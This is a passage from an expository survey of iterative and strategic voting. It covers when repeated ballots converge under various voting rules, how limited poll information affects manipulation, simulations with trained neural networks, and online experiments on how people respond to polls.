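| k-approval, k from 2 to m − 2 | Can cycle | Can fail under any restriction |
| Borda | Can cycle | Can fail under any restriction |
| Other positional scoring rules | Can cycle | Not settled |

Lev and Rosenschein and, independently, Reyhani and Wilson proved that iterative voting converges under veto. Lev and Rosenschein also found that convergence is not guaranteed under the $k$-approval rules, which lie between plurality and veto.

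The plurality cycle of Ruth, Sam and Tom can also occur under approval voting, since each of them can choose to approve a single candidate. Neither voter who changes their ballot could elect a candidate they like better by approving more. The same ballots also cycle under range voting if each vote is replaced with ten points.

The plurality theorem also suggests a way to ensure that ballots stop changing under approval and range voting. If a voter can elect a candidate with some ballot, she can also do it by giving that candidate the maximum score and everyone else zero. If every voter who moves uses such a ballot, those who have moved are in effect casting plurality votes on top of the fixed scores of those who have not. Direct replies under plurality always end. A voter's first move can restart the process, but there are only $n$ first moves, so the ballots eventually stop changing. However,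 everyone who moves gives up the extra detail that approval and range ballots allow.

Under Borda, no similar fix guarantees that ballots stop changing. Suppose the only voters are Ruth, who ranks A, B, C, and Sam, who ranks C, B, A. Ties again break in the order A, B, C, and both voters start with truthful ballots.

| Ruth's ballot | Sam's ballot | Points (A, B, C) | Winner | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
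| A, B, C | C, B, A | 2, 2, 2 | A | Sam switches to B, C, A |
| A, B, C | B, C, A | 2, 3, 1 | B | Ruth switches to A, C, B |
| A, C, B | B, C, A | 2, 2, 2 | A | Sam switches to C, B, A |
| A, C, B | C, B, A | 2, 1, 3 | C | Ruth switches to A, B, C |

Changing the order of moves would not make the ballots stop changing, because these two voters have no stable profile. Ruth can always answer Sam's ballot with one that elects A, her first choice, and Sam can always answer hers with one that defeats A, his last choice. Borda is therefore not even weakly acyclic. Lev and Rosenschein show that changing the tie-breaking rule cannot guarantee convergence either.

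All known failures of weak acyclicity for Borda and $k$-approval involve two voters. Meir and colleagues think these rules may be weakly acyclic with more voters, but nobody has shown it.

In *Convergence and Quality of Iterative Voting Under Non-Scoring Rules*, Koolyk, Strangway and colleagues (2017) examined the major voting rules that do not add up points and found that none of them is certain to converge under best responses either. These include Copeland, maximin and the single transferable vote, which eliminates candidates one by one.

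### Stopping voters from using every move

Some researchers guarantee convergence by assuming that voters change their ballots only in simple ways. Meir's survey describes two such restrictions from Grandi and colleagues (2013). Under "second chance", a voter whose first and second choices are both losing moves her second choice to the top of her ballot. If voters start with truthful ballots, each does this at most once, so the process must end under any voting rule. Under "best upgrade", a voter makes a best response only if it favours a candidate she ranks above the current winner. This guarantees convergence for positional scoring rules, Copeland and maximin.

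Obraztsova and colleagues (2015) studied smaller ballot changes, such as raising a candidate by one place when that is enough to make the candidate win. They identified shared features of these types of change and used them to prove convergence for several combinations of change and voting rule. For example, Borda converges under the one-place change when voters start with truthful ballots.

A drawback of these results is that voters may stop while they still have something to gain. In the Borda example, Sam switches to B, C, A under "second chance", which elects B. Ruth then keeps her ballot, since B is her second choice. The process ends after one move, although Ruth could still elect A by submitting A, C, B. Direct replies under plurality do not have this drawback, since they never rule out a voter's best result.

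An organiser could impose a similar limit by allowing each person only a fixed number of changes. The ballots would then eventually stop changing, but people who have used up their changes may still want to change their ballots again.

### Why simulations almost always settle

Meir reports that simulated votes nearly always converge, usually quickly, even under rules that can cycle in theory. The simulations generate random preferences, pick voters at random to move and stop when nobody wants to change. Moving in random order is a good way to find a way out of a cycle, like the one Tom had, and Meir offers weak acyclicity as part of the explanation. Weak acyclicity has been proved for plurality with random tie-breaking but is still a conjecture for most other rules.

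When the electorate is large, one ballot can hardly ever change the winner, so the first set of ballots is almost always stable. It can also be stable with only seventeen voters, as in the earlier example, where C leads the truthful count by seven points under veto and three under Borda, and no single voter can elect a candidate she prefers to C.

A high rate of convergence in such simulations is therefore weak evidence about votes in which people do want to change their ballots. It is even weaker evidence about large elections in which voters respond to polls without expecting to decide the result alone. Describing those voters requires a different model. In many elections they also revise their choices at the same time, because thousands of people read each new poll before the next one comes out.

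### Approval voters who all revise after each poll

In *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting*, Kloeckner (2022) studies approval elections in which all voters read the same poll and then choose new ballots. The voters follow the Leader Rule, which the economist Jean-François Laslier proposed. Under this rule, which always produces a sincere ballot, a voter approves every candidate she prefers to the expected winner, and approves the expected winner only if she prefers that candidate to the runner-up.

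In one of Kloeckner's examples, twelve voters never stop changing their ballots. Some of them are indifferent between two candidates, and the five C supporters approve only C.

| Voters | Preferences | Approve after a poll led by A, with B second | Approve after a poll led by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C | A | A and B |
| 1 | A, then B and C equally | A | A |
| 3 | B, A, C | B | A and B |
| 5 | C, then A and B equally | C | C |
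| Total (A, B, C) | | 4, 3, 5 | 7, 6, 5 |

When A leads and B is second, supporters of each candidate stop approving the other, and C wins with 5 approvals. Seven of the twelve voters rank C last, alone or tied, so when C leads, those who withdrew an approval restore it and A returns to the top. The winner therefore depends on whether the number of polls is odd or even.

Everyone in this example reacts reasonably to the poll, but six people make the same change at once, each acting as though the other totals would stay the same. If they had changed their ballots one at a time and seen each new count, the later voters could have noticed C catching up.

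The loop continues even if 15 per cent of voters keep their old ballots after each poll. More generally, Kloeckner proves that a cycle without ties continues under small changes in voters' behaviour. In another of his examples, with four candidates and seven groups of voters, the Condorcet winner comes second in every round while the other three candidates take turns leading.

To see how common such cases are, Kloeckner generated 100,000 random sets of preferences for each of several assumptions about the electorate, with six candidates and twenty groups of voters. He looked for cycles or stable results that miss a Condorcet winner. Under the Leader Rule, these were possible in at most 1.3 per cent of the electorates that had a Condorcet winner, and in none of those where voters and candidates lay along a single left–right line. If voters refused to approve anyone below a personal limit,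 the figure rose to between 3 and 15 per cent and was highest for electorates along a single line. These figures exclude cycles in which the Condorcet winner leads throughout, so they understate how often ballots keep changing.

Plurality voting is more stable when voters treat the scores as approximate. As Kloeckner notes, Meir proved in 2015 that if these voters are cautious in certain ways, they eventually stop changing their ballots, even if any number of them can change them at the same time.

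### Groups that move together

Voters may also agree to change their ballots together instead of reacting separately to a poll. In *Complexity of (Non-)Convergence in Iterative Voting*, Goldberg, Mavronicolas and Wąs (2026) let any group move under plurality if every member prefers the new winner and votes for that candidate. A profile is stable only if no group can make such a move. They give an example with five voters and three candidates in which stable profiles exist, but no series of these moves starting from truthful ballots reaches one.

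Deciding whether a vote can reach a stable profile within a given number of group moves is NP-complete. A proposed series of moves is easy to check, but no known method answers the question quickly in every case. Deciding whether there is a cycle of a given length is also NP-complete when voters can have different weights.

The proof about cycles uses an old puzzle, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Goldberg and colleagues give each number to a voter as her weight and start everyone on C. All these voters prefer B to C and C to A. If a group with exactly half the weight moves to B, B leads by so little that one further voter can give A the lead, and everyone then returns to C. If the group has more than half the weight, B's lead is too large for that voter to overturn and the process stops. Finding the cycle therefore means solving the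 puzzle. A computer can still try every possibility for a small committee, so the result mainly rules out a quick general test for large votes.

Goldberg and colleagues separately consider two voters who change their ballots without coordinating. Whenever a voter's favourite isn't leading, that voter ranks the favourite first and the leader last. Both voters prefer the same two candidates to all others, but in opposite orders. If they change their ballots simultaneously, every candidate can lead in turn, including the one they both like least, before the ballots repeat. This happens under a broad class of voting rules and with any number of candidates from three upwards.

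### When one revision is enough

In a plurality election with thousands of voters, almost nobody who best-responds to the exact totals has a reason to change their ballot. In *Trembling toward Duverger*, Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) model voters who still care which ballot they cast. Each voter sees the exact totals but thinks that every other ballot has the same tiny, independent chance of changing. Game theorists call this a trembling-hand belief. The voter chooses the ballot with the best expected result as that chance shrinks towards zero. No ballot actually changes by accident in the model.

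Weigel and colleagues study voters who all start with truthful ballots, see the same poll and revise simultaneously. They prove that if the two leading candidates are each at least four votes ahead of every other candidate, ballots stop changing after one revision. In that revision, each voter votes for whichever of the two leaders she prefers, and afterward nobody wants to change again.

To see why, take a voter who removes her own ballot from the poll and looks at the rest. Suppose A is $d$ votes ahead of B, and both are at least three votes ahead of everyone else. Each ballot that moves from A to B closes the gap between them by two, so $r = \lceil d/2 \rceil$ changes are enough to make her vote count between A and B. After that many changes, whichever ballots they involve, A's lead over any third candidate is still at least

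$$d + 3 - 2r \geq 2$$

so a vote for a third candidate cannot make that candidate win or even tie. When each change is very unlikely, cases that need more changes hardly matter by comparison. Her choice therefore comes down to A or B. The published lead has to be four because removing her own ballot can reduce it by one.

After the revision, the third candidates have no votes. Both leaders still have their original supporters, at least four each, so by the same argument no voter changes their ballot.

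The seventeen voters just meet the condition, since A and B have 7 votes each and C has 3. All three C supporters move to B together, whereas only one moved with exact best responses. The count becomes 7 for A, 10 for B and 0 for C, even though C would beat either rival in a two-way vote.

Weigel and colleagues then ask how often the condition fails when $N$ voters' preferences are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Failure requires the second and third candidates to finish within three votes of each other, which becomes rarer as the electorate grows. The probability that one revision is not enough is at most of order

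$$N^{-1/2}$$

so quadrupling the electorate halves the bound. If two candidates are each more popular than all the others in that distribution, the probability falls much faster, at an exponential rate. These results fit Duverger's law, the observation that plurality elections tend to concentrate support on two candidates.

The four-vote condition is sufficient but not necessary. With three candidates, the runner-up needs to lead the third by only two votes, or by one if the gap between the leaders is even. Otherwise, a second revision may be needed. In one example, A, B and C start with 4, 3 and 2 votes. The three B supporters like A almost as much and see C close behind, so they move to A. At the same time, the two C supporters move to B, and the count becomes 7, 2, 0. Since C now has no votes, the original B supporters return to B, who wins 5 to 4.

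### Plurality cycles with three candidates

In some close races, voters never stop changing their ballots. Weigel and colleagues describe four voters, two of whom rank A, B, C, while one ranks B, C, A and one ranks C, B, A. A starts with two votes, and B and C with one each. The last two voters each try to create a tie with A by voting for the other's candidate, so they swap ballots, and in the next round they swap back. A wins every round with the same 2, 1, 1 totals, so anyone watching only the totals would think that voting had ended.

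In other cases the totals change as well. In a six-voter example, each candidate starts with two votes. The supporters of A and B switch to C, their second choice, while one C supporter switches to A and the other to B, so C has four votes and A and B have one each. The C supporters then switch back, and all six vote for C. In the next round everyone returns to their favourite, which restores the three-way tie. Another six-voter cycle lasts four rounds, and A and B each lead alone at some point.

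Larger electorates allow longer cycles. For every odd number $\ell \geq 3$, Weigel and colleagues construct an election with $3(\ell+4)$ voters in which the vote totals repeat every $\ell$ rounds and the ballots every $2\ell$. With 27 voters, the totals repeat after five rounds and the ballots after ten. C leads throughout these long cycles, so publishing only the leader's name would make the vote look settled while the totals and ballots kept changing.

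The cycles require carefully chosen preferences, and the bound on failure implies that they are unlikely in a large random electorate. They are harder to rule out in a small committee with three evenly matched options, where a gap of one or two votes is common. Several of the cycles depend on all voters revising their ballots at once. Weigel and colleagues leave open whether voters with these beliefs could still cycle if they moved one at a time.

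## How repeated voting behaves when only part of the result is published

If an organiser publishes only the current leader's name, the leader changes a limited number of times under many voting rules, including some that can cycle forever when every score is visible. Voters may still change their ballots without end, because they cannot see the gap and keep trying to close it.

### Seventeen voters who hear only who leads

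In the seventeen-voter plurality example, A and B have 7 truthful votes each, C has 3, and A leads on the tie-break. Suppose voters learn only the leader's name and a C supporter again moves first, switching to B. B then leads with 8 votes to A's 7 and C's 2.

With visible scores, voting ended there. Now the seven A supporters hear only that B leads. Because they rank B last and don't know that C is six votes behind, each can safely try C, their second choice. If that changes nothing, they can safely go back to A. Nobody else has a safe change. For example, the C supporter who moved to B would risk electing A by going back.

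B keeps 8 votes while the A supporters move back and forth, so C overtakes B only when all seven are voting for C at the same time. A then has 0 votes, B has 8 and C has 9. Returning to A could now let B win, so the seven stay with C and the voting stops. If one of the seven, picked at random, changes her vote each time, C overtakes B after 161 changes on average, so B can still lose after leading for a hundred changes.

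### Why the lead stops changing hands

Endriss and colleagues prove that the lead eventually stops changing by assigning a number to each set of ballots. Let $w$ be the leader, $s(w)$ the leader's score, $m$ the number of candidates and $\text{index}(w)$ the leader's place in the tie-breaking order. The number is

$$G = s(w) + \frac{m - \text{index}(w)}{m+1}$$

The fraction is always less than one and matters only in a tie. In the example, $G$ is 7.5 when A leads, 8.25 when B leads and 9 when C leads.

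A voter who puts her last choice at the bottom of her ballot cannot safely take points from any other leader, because her last choice might be just behind and win. If her last choice is the leader, her ballot already gives the leader no points. The leader's score therefore does not fall, and anyone who takes the lead must overtake it, so $G$ rises with every change of leader. Since $G$ has only finitely many possible values, the lead can change only finitely often.

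Endriss and colleagues prove that repeated voting reaches what they call a stable outcome when voters start truthfully and change their ballots one at a time, in any order. Under Copeland and maximin, the theorem holds for any safe change. Under positional scoring rules, it holds if voters choose the safe ballot that reverses the fewest pairs of candidates on their current ballot. These rules include Borda, under which two voters with full information can cycle forever.

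### Voters who raise their last choice

The proof works only if voters keep their last choice at the bottom of their ballots. Raising that candidate could elect them, so it is safe only when they already lead. Suppose Ruth ranks the candidates A > B > C, Sam ranks them B > C > A, and Tom ranks them C > A > B. Under Copeland, every candidate wins one contest and loses one, so A leads on the tie-break. If Sam submits C > A > B instead, he raises A, his last choice, but elects C, whom he prefers to A.

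The proof for Copeland and maximin does not cover ballots like this one, so it is complete only for voters who never raise their last choice. Sam would lose nothing by following that restriction here, because the ballot C, B, A also elects C.

Endriss and colleagues use the same three voters to argue that scoring rules need the restriction to small changes. A first place earns 3 points, a second place 2 and a third place none, so all three candidates start with 5 points and A leads on the tie-break. They describe a cycle that begins when Sam submits C, A, B, which elects C. Ruth then switches to B, C, A, which doesn't change the winner. Sam returns to his true ranking, which elects B, and Ruth then returns to hers.

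The cycle fails at its first step, because A still wins after Sam changes his ballot, with 7 points to C's 6 and B's 2. Changing the points would not repair the cycle. If Sam's first move did elect C instead of A, he could not safely return to his old ballot later. As far as he knew, the other ballots might be unchanged, and then returning would elect A, his last choice.

With enough voters, scoring rules do not need the restriction at all. Subtract from $G$ the points that each voter's ballot gives to her own last choice:

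$$H = G - \sum_i s_i(\ell_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is voter $i$'s last choice and $s_i(\ell_i)$ is the number of points her ballot gives that candidate. When another candidate leads, a safe change cannot help her last choice more than it helps the leader, because in a large enough electorate her last choice might be just behind. When her last choice leads, they are the same candidate, so the change affects both equally. $H$ therefore never falls, and it rises whenever the leader changes, so the leader must eventually stop changing.

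The winner can stay the same while ballots keep changing, so a stable outcome is a weaker condition than a stable profile. Endriss and colleagues describe a voter who ranks A, B, C and knows only that C leads. If C is far ahead and the voter does not remember her earlier attempts, she can keep swapping A and B on her ballot forever. An organiser who waits for the ballots to stop changing may therefore never finish, but stopping when the leader seems settled may be too early.

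### Knowing less and trying more

Reijngoud and Endriss identify two opposing effects of giving a voter less information. She may change her ballot more often, because she thinks she could change the winner when she cannot. She may also change it less often, because she avoids risks and can rule out fewer bad results. They find it hard to predict which effect is stronger, though their simulations suggest that it depends partly on the numbers of voters and candidates.

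In one simulation of plurality voting, voters saw the order of the candidates but not their scores. Each election had 50 voters and five candidates, with all rankings equally likely, and only elections with a Condorcet winner were kept. All voters started with truthful ballots, and in each round one voter made a safe change if anyone had one. After 10,000 rounds, ballots had stopped changing in 38 per cent of the elections. When scores are visible, plurality voters of a similar kind are certain to stop changing their ballots.

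That figure concerns ballots, so the winner may have been settled in many of the other 62 per cent. The theorem for winner-only information does not guarantee this, because knowing the order of the candidates can make it safe to stop voting for the leader. Suppose the order is A, B, C and a voter who ranks B, A, C is voting for A. She can safely switch to B, because C is not ahead of B now and cannot be after B gains a vote. If she knew only that A led, C might be close behind A, so she would have to keep voting for A.

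In the seventeen-voter example, publishing the order has the opposite effect and ends the voting after one move, because A's supporters know that C is third. The amount the organiser publishes therefore does not reliably predict how many changes people will make.

The simulated voters also responded only to the latest announcement. Real people would probably give up after switching from A to C and back several times without effect, so the simulation likely overstates how long they would keep switching.

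### Voters who treat the scores as approximate

Voters can also be uncertain when every score is public, because a poll may be wrong or others may still change their minds. The local-dominance model of Meir and colleagues (2014) describes such voters without requiring them to estimate probabilities. A voter leaves out her own ballot and considers every count that differs from the published one by at most $r$ added or removed votes in total.

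One candidate locally dominates another if voting for the first instead of the second helps the voter in at least one of those counts and harms her in none, as in a safe manipulation. If any candidates locally dominate her current choice, she switches to her favorite among them. Otherwise she keeps her ballot.

If the voter's current candidate cannot win within her margin $r$ and at least two others can, she switches to her favourite among those who can, unless she is already sure of the result. She plays an exact best response when $r = 0$ and learns nothing from the scores when $r$ is very large.

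In the earlier example of 100 voters split 45, 40 and 15 between A, B and C, suppose ties favour A. A C supporter who prefers B to A will move to B if her margin is between 5 and 30 votes. Below that range she is sure that A will win, and above it she thinks C still has a chance.

The same pattern appears with the seventeen voters if they all use the same margin and move one at a time.

| Margin r | C supporters who move to B | Final count (A, B, C) | Winner |
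|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7, 8, 2 | B |
| 1 | 2 | 7, 9, 1 | B |
| 2 to 4 | 3 | 7, 10, 0 | B |
| 5 or more | 0 | 7, 7, 3 | A |

The number of strategic ballots triples with a little uncertainty and falls to zero with more. Publishing rounded or slightly inaccurate scores could therefore increase strategic voting if voters respond by allowing for a wider margin of error.

Meir and colleagues found this rise and fall in all 108 preference distributions they simulated, as $r$ went from 0 to 15. The margin that produced the most changes was larger in larger electorates. With ten voters, it was usually zero.

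If all voters have the same margin, start from their truthful votes and move one at a time, they reach a stable profile after at most $n(m-1)$ changes, where $n$ is the number of voters. This is the same limit as for exact best responses, and the same proof works if a contender is defined as any candidate who could win with $r+1$ more votes.

### Different margins and simultaneous changes

Meir (2018) proves in *Plurality Voting under Uncertainty* that voters eventually stop changing their ballots, even when some trust polls more than others and many revise their choices at once. This holds whatever margin of error each voter allows for and whatever ballots they start with. The result for simultaneous changes assumes an electorate so large that a single voter has negligible weight. With a finite number of voters, the proof requires them to move one at a time, and small groups that revise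 together can still cycle through the same ballots.

In this version, the margin is a percentage of each candidate's score. With a margin of 15 per cent, a candidate with at least $1/1.15^2$, or about 76 per cent, of the leader's votes can win. If the leader has 45 votes, a candidate with 40 can win but one with 15 cannot.

Meir proves the theorem by supposing that there is a cycle and finding the moment when one of its candidates has the fewest votes that any of them ever has. A voter who switches to that candidate must think the candidate can win, so she must also think the candidate she is leaving can win, since that candidate has at least as many votes. When the margin is positive, she leaves a possible winner only if she prefers every other possible winner. But she had switched to the candidate she is now leaving earlier in the cycle, which required her to like some other possible winner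 less. Meir shows that these two conditions contradict each other.

The guarantee depends on voters being reluctant to move. Meir also considers voters who minimise their worst-case regret, the most they could lose by choosing the wrong ballot. They always vote for their favourite among the candidates who can win, even if that means leaving a candidate who could also win. If everyone has the same margin and starts truthfully, they behave like local-dominance voters. Meir gives an example with two different margins and six candidates in which no stable profile exists.

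### Sets of probabilities

*An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty*, by Surugue and Destercke, replaces the single margin with a set of probabilities. This can represent a voter who thinks that somebody is more likely to vote for A than for B but cannot say how much more likely.

It can also represent a voter who spreads her confidence over several margins. Suppose a poll of 30 voters gives three candidates 10, 9 and 11 votes. She might put 50 per cent of her confidence in the scores being within one vote of the truth, 30 per cent in two votes and 20 per cent in three. She values switching her vote at 1 if it gives her a better winner, 0 if it makes no difference and −1 if it gives her a worse one. For each margin she finds the lowest and highest values the switch could have. She then averages the lowest values and the highest values separately, weighting each margin by her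 confidence in it.

A pessimistic voter switches only if the average of the lowest values is at least zero and the average of the highest values is above zero. Every margin includes some count in which one ballot makes no difference, so the lowest values are never above zero. Their average can therefore reach zero only if the switch does no harm at any margin. Such a switch is a local-dominance move, and Surugue and Destercke use Meir's results to show that these voters reach a stable profile.

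The result also holds for voters who combine the two averages, as long as the lowest values get more than half the weight. Such a voter may accept a switch that could do harm at her widest margin. But the total can be positive only if, at some narrower margin, the switch helps in at least one count and harms in none.

Surugue and Destercke also give an example in which ten voters are supposed to cycle because they treat all counts within one vote of the published one as equally likely. The moves do not follow that rule. In the second move, a voter leaves C, her favourite, for A when the four candidates have 3, 2, 3 and 2 votes. Switching gives her a worse winner in two of the nine counts she considers and a better one in none. The example therefore does not show that voters who weigh nearby counts equally can cycle.

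### What a change of leader gives away

People remember earlier rounds, and a sequence of leaders reveals more than a single leader's name. Suppose a plurality voter moves from a trailing candidate to B, nobody else changes, and the lead passes from A to B. If A wins ties, A and B must have been level before the move. If B wins ties, B must have been one vote behind. The voter also knows that switching back would put A back in the lead, which gives her a good reason to keep her strategic ballot.

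Several voters can measure a larger gap together. In the 45, 40, 15 example, suppose C supporters move to B one at a time while everyone else keeps the same vote and A wins ties. B takes the lead on the sixth move, so the voters can infer that A originally led B by five votes. Even if they stop after three moves with no change of leader, they know that the gap was at least three.

Voters can use a change of leader to infer how close the scores were only if they know how many ballots have changed. If dozens of people change their votes between two announcements, a new leader shows only that their changes together were enough to close the gap. Voters therefore learn much more from frequent announcements in a small committee than from occasional ones in a large vote.

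Reijngoud and Endriss note that their model could include this kind of memory by letting voters combine what they learned in earlier rounds. *Learning agents for iterative voting* simulates a simpler kind of learning in repeated plurality elections. Each voter receives a reward that depends on who wins and adjusts her strategy by reinforcement learning, which favours choices that were rewarded in the past. In the simulations, the voters' collective decisions became about as good as those of well-known voting procedures.

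Hiding the scores but naming the leader after every round does not keep the scores secret for long in a small group that wants to know them. Even if the counting method of Dery and colleagues hid every total perfectly, voters could still work out the gap between the two leading candidates from the sequence of winners.

### When nothing is published

If the organiser publishes nothing until the end, a voter learns nothing from one round that she could use in the next. In every round, her information set contains every possible combination of other people's ballots. She also knows that the other voters have nothing new to respond to.

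Reijngoud and Endriss show that if a rule is immune to manipulation when a given kind of information is published, cautious voters who start truthfully never change their ballots. When nothing is published, this result applies to every positional scoring rule, provided there are enough voters. A voter with a firm belief about the other ballots may vote strategically from the start, but she has no reason to reconsider in later rounds, so the whole process is equivalent to a single vote by secret ballot.

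For this to hold, the organiser must also hide the less obvious signs of how the vote is going. If voting continues until nobody changes a ballot, people can infer from the announcement of another round that somebody did. They learn more if the organiser publishes the number of changed ballots. News from outside the vote can also give people a reason to change their ballots.

Without published information about earlier rounds, extra rounds only let people correct mistakes or change their minds for their own reasons. An organiser who wants repeated voting to help a group find a compromise has to publish something for people to respond to, and some of them can then use it to vote strategically.

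## How much strategic ballots gain and how often people cast them

Even if a voting rule allows a safe manipulation in some profile, voters may gain almost nothing from strategic voting on average. People may also miss chances to gain, or abandon their favourite when doing so cannot help them. Researchers have estimated the possible gain by training computer programs to vote strategically, and have studied how people actually vote by paying participants to play voting games with assigned preferences.

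### Neural networks that learn to manipulate

In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025) trained more than 100,000 neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, to cast strategic ballots in small committees. Each network acts for one voter. It receives her utility for each candidate (a number for how much she wants that candidate to win) and some information about everybody's truthful ballots. It then submits a ranking, while all the other voters submit their true ones. The elections have 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. With 6 candidates, the network chooses among 720 possible rankings.

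The experiments covered eight voting rules and six kinds of information. Some networks received each candidate's number of first-choice votes, some only the order of the candidates by those numbers, and some only the candidate who would win if everyone voted truthfully. The rest received the majority graph, either alone, with the size of each majority, or with the majorities ranked by size. The information always included the manipulator's own truthful ballot.

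Holliday and colleagues call the gain from a ballot its profitability:

$$\frac{EU(\text{submitted ballot}) - EU(\text{truthful ballot})}{U(\text{first choice}) - U(\text{last choice})}$$

$U$ is the voter's utility for a candidate, and $EU$ is her expected utility from the result, since a random draw breaks ties. In the seventeen-voter plurality example, A and B have 7 votes each and C has 3. One C supporter values C at 10, B at 6 and A at 0. If she votes truthfully, A and B tie and her expected utility is 3. Switching to B elects B outright and raises it to 6, so the profitability is (6 − 3)/10, or 0.3. Profitability is 1 when a strategic ballot changes the winner from her last choice to her first, zero when it doesn't change the result, and negative when it makes the result worse for her.

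The benchmark is an ideal manipulator, who sees every ballot and always submits the best reply. Under plurality, networks given only the order of the candidates gained about as much as those given the totals. Replacing the scores with a ranked list therefore does little to reduce a strategic voter's gain in a small committee.

First-choice totals were much less useful under other rules. With six candidates, the networks gained from them only under plurality and perhaps, barely, under Borda. This does not show that Borda scores are safe to publish, because the networks saw first-choice totals rather than Borda totals, which are as useful to a voter as full ballots.

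How much the networks gained from knowing only the winner varied widely between rules. Under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices until somebody has a majority, they achieved 30 to 40 per cent of the ideal manipulator's gain. They gained little or nothing under minimax (another name for maximin) and Split Cycle, a Condorcet-consistent rule that discards the weakest majority in every cycle. When given the majority graph, however, they came closer to the ideal manipulator under minimax and Split Cycle than under instant runoff. Which rule is most resistant to manipulation therefore depends on what the organiser publishes.

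Maximin has safe manipulations under winner-only information, but the simulations suggest that they seldom change the result. Some of the networks did worse on average than truthful voting, which would have scored exactly zero. Their training rewarded them for picking the best ballot and ignored how much harm a wrong one did, so the losses reflect the networks' mistakes rather than a risk that a careful voter would face.

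Under plurality with ten or more voters and a fixed tie-break, a voter who sees only the majority graph has no safe manipulation. Yet when each voter's utilities were independent random numbers, sufficiently large networks in the simulations learned to profit from that graph under all eight rules, including plurality. They could do so because a ballot that sometimes elects a worse candidate can still raise a voter's average utility if it helps more often or by more than it hurts. Immunity to safe manipulation therefore protects a vote only against voters who won't take that risk.

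Computational difficulty gave little protection either. Networks learned to gain under Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores, even though working out how to elect a chosen candidate under it is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow. An ideal manipulator gained more when there were more candidates, but the share of that gain the networks captured fell as the number rose from three to six.

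The gain from strategic ballots also depends on how voters' preferences arise. When Holliday and colleagues placed voters and candidates at random points on a plane, so that each voter preferred nearby candidates, even the best networks could not gain from strategic ballots under minimax, Nanson or Split Cycle.

All these figures are for a single manipulator who votes once among truthful voters. None of the six conditions withheld all information, so the simulations do not estimate how much a strategic voter could still gain under complete secrecy.

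### Voters who learn who can still win

Some voting systems ask voters to compare candidates one pair at a time instead of giving a full ranking, a process called preference elicitation. This saves effort because the system can stop once no further answer could change the winner. *Lie on the Fly* (Naamani-Dery, Obraztsova and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens if voters learn the intermediate results. In its Borda model, a voting centre picks a voter, tells her which candidates can still win, and asks which of two candidates she prefers.

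The voter cannot take back an answer, and the centre would notice a contradiction, so to lie safely she needs a complete false ranking that agrees with all her earlier answers. Suppose her true ranking is A, B, C, only B and C can still win, and the centre asks her to compare A with B. If she says she prefers B, she can answer later questions as if her ranking were B, A, C. That ranking puts B two places above C instead of one, so B gains a point on C. She loses nothing by placing A lower, since A can no longer win.

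Naamani-Dery and colleagues prove that a false ranking is safe only if it keeps all the possible winners in the voter's true order, narrows no gap between neighbouring possible winners, and widens at least one. If it narrowed a gap, those two candidates might turn out to be almost level, and the false ranking could elect the one the voter likes less.

A cautious voter therefore answers truthfully whenever both candidates in the question can still win. A "careful" centre uses this by asking only such questions until none remain.

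To see how often voters would lie, Naamani-Dery and colleagues simulated votes with real rankings of sushi, T-shirts and university courses. They used between 4 and 100 voters, all of whom lied whenever they could do so safely. The table gives the average share of false answers, and how often lying changed the winner when the centre chose its questions at random and took no precautions.

| Data | Candidates | False answers | Votes with a changed winner |
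|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 10 | 0.3% | 9% |
| Courses, 2003 | 8 | 0.3% | 11% |
| Courses, 2004 | 7 | 0.5% | 13% |
| T-shirts | 11 | 0.3% | 16% |

They conclude that publishing the list of possible winners is "quite safe from a manipulation perspective". That seems generous, because twenty people comparing ten candidates may answer several hundred questions between them, so even if only 0.3 per cent of answers are false, a typical vote can include one. Under the least protected procedure, a few false answers changed the winner in up to one vote in six.

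When the careful centre chose at random among the safe questions, voters lied less and the winner changed less often. The protection was weaker when the centre also tried to finish quickly by asking about the candidate with the highest current score, because fewer of those questions were safe. That method needed fewer questions overall, so an organiser has to choose between a short process and one that offers few openings for lying.

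### What people do with a poll

Simulated voters cast a strategic ballot whenever their programming allows it. Tal and colleagues studied how real people vote by recruiting participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In the poll experiment, 134 people voted in 2,379 elections with three candidates. A participant received 10 cents if her assigned first choice won, 5 cents for her second and nothing for her last. She saw a poll, voted once under plurality and then saw the result. A computer drew the other votes at random, in proportion to the poll.

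A voter's ballot hardly affected her pay. With 103 voters and a poll of 46, 31 and 26, the two leading candidates had about a 0.9 per cent chance of tying. With 1,009 voters or more, the chance that one vote would matter was negligible, as it is in most public elections.

Participants cast about 5 per cent of their votes for their last choice, which could never benefit them. Most of these votes came from a few people who seemed to click almost at random. Another group voted for their first choice every time. The next table leaves out both groups and covers only the polls with 1,009 voters.

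| Position of the voter's first choice in the poll | What participants did |
|---|---|
| First | 92% voted for their first choice |
| Second | 70% voted for their first choice |
| Last, with their second choice in second place | 64% moved to their second choice |
| Last, with their second choice in the lead | 73% moved to their second choice |

When their favourite had little chance, roughly two in three of these participants compromised, even though they could hardly expect to change the result. The order of the candidates influenced them far more than the gaps between them. Tal and colleagues varied the leader's margin and the distance to last place, and neither had a statistically significant effect in these polls. The distance to last place did matter in the polls of 103 voters, where people were more willing to stay with a candidate who was only just behind. Like the trained networks,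 people relied mostly on the order, but they did so because they mostly ignored the exact scores, whereas the networks had little more to gain from them.

Some participants also abandoned a favourite who was in second place and voted for the leader. This is a bandwagon effect, in which voters switch to a candidate because they see that candidate leading. *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (2024) cites studies that found the same effect in French and Brazilian elections.

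Some voters in the experiment switched to the leader even though doing so could only lower their expected pay. They knew what each candidate was worth to them, so they had no reason to take the lead as a sign of quality, as voters in a real election might. Tal and colleagues suggest that voting for the leader may feel like a default choice that takes no thought. If so, hiding an interim tally removes a source of distorted ballots that the theory of best responses does not predict.

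Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information*, roughly estimate how common these types are from data on 595 people in the same series of experiments. About 10 to 15 per cent always voted truthfully. Another 40 per cent compromised when their favourite was last and otherwise tended to vote truthfully. About half compromised when their favourite was last and also voted for the leader when the leader was their second choice.

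### How people weigh popularity against preference

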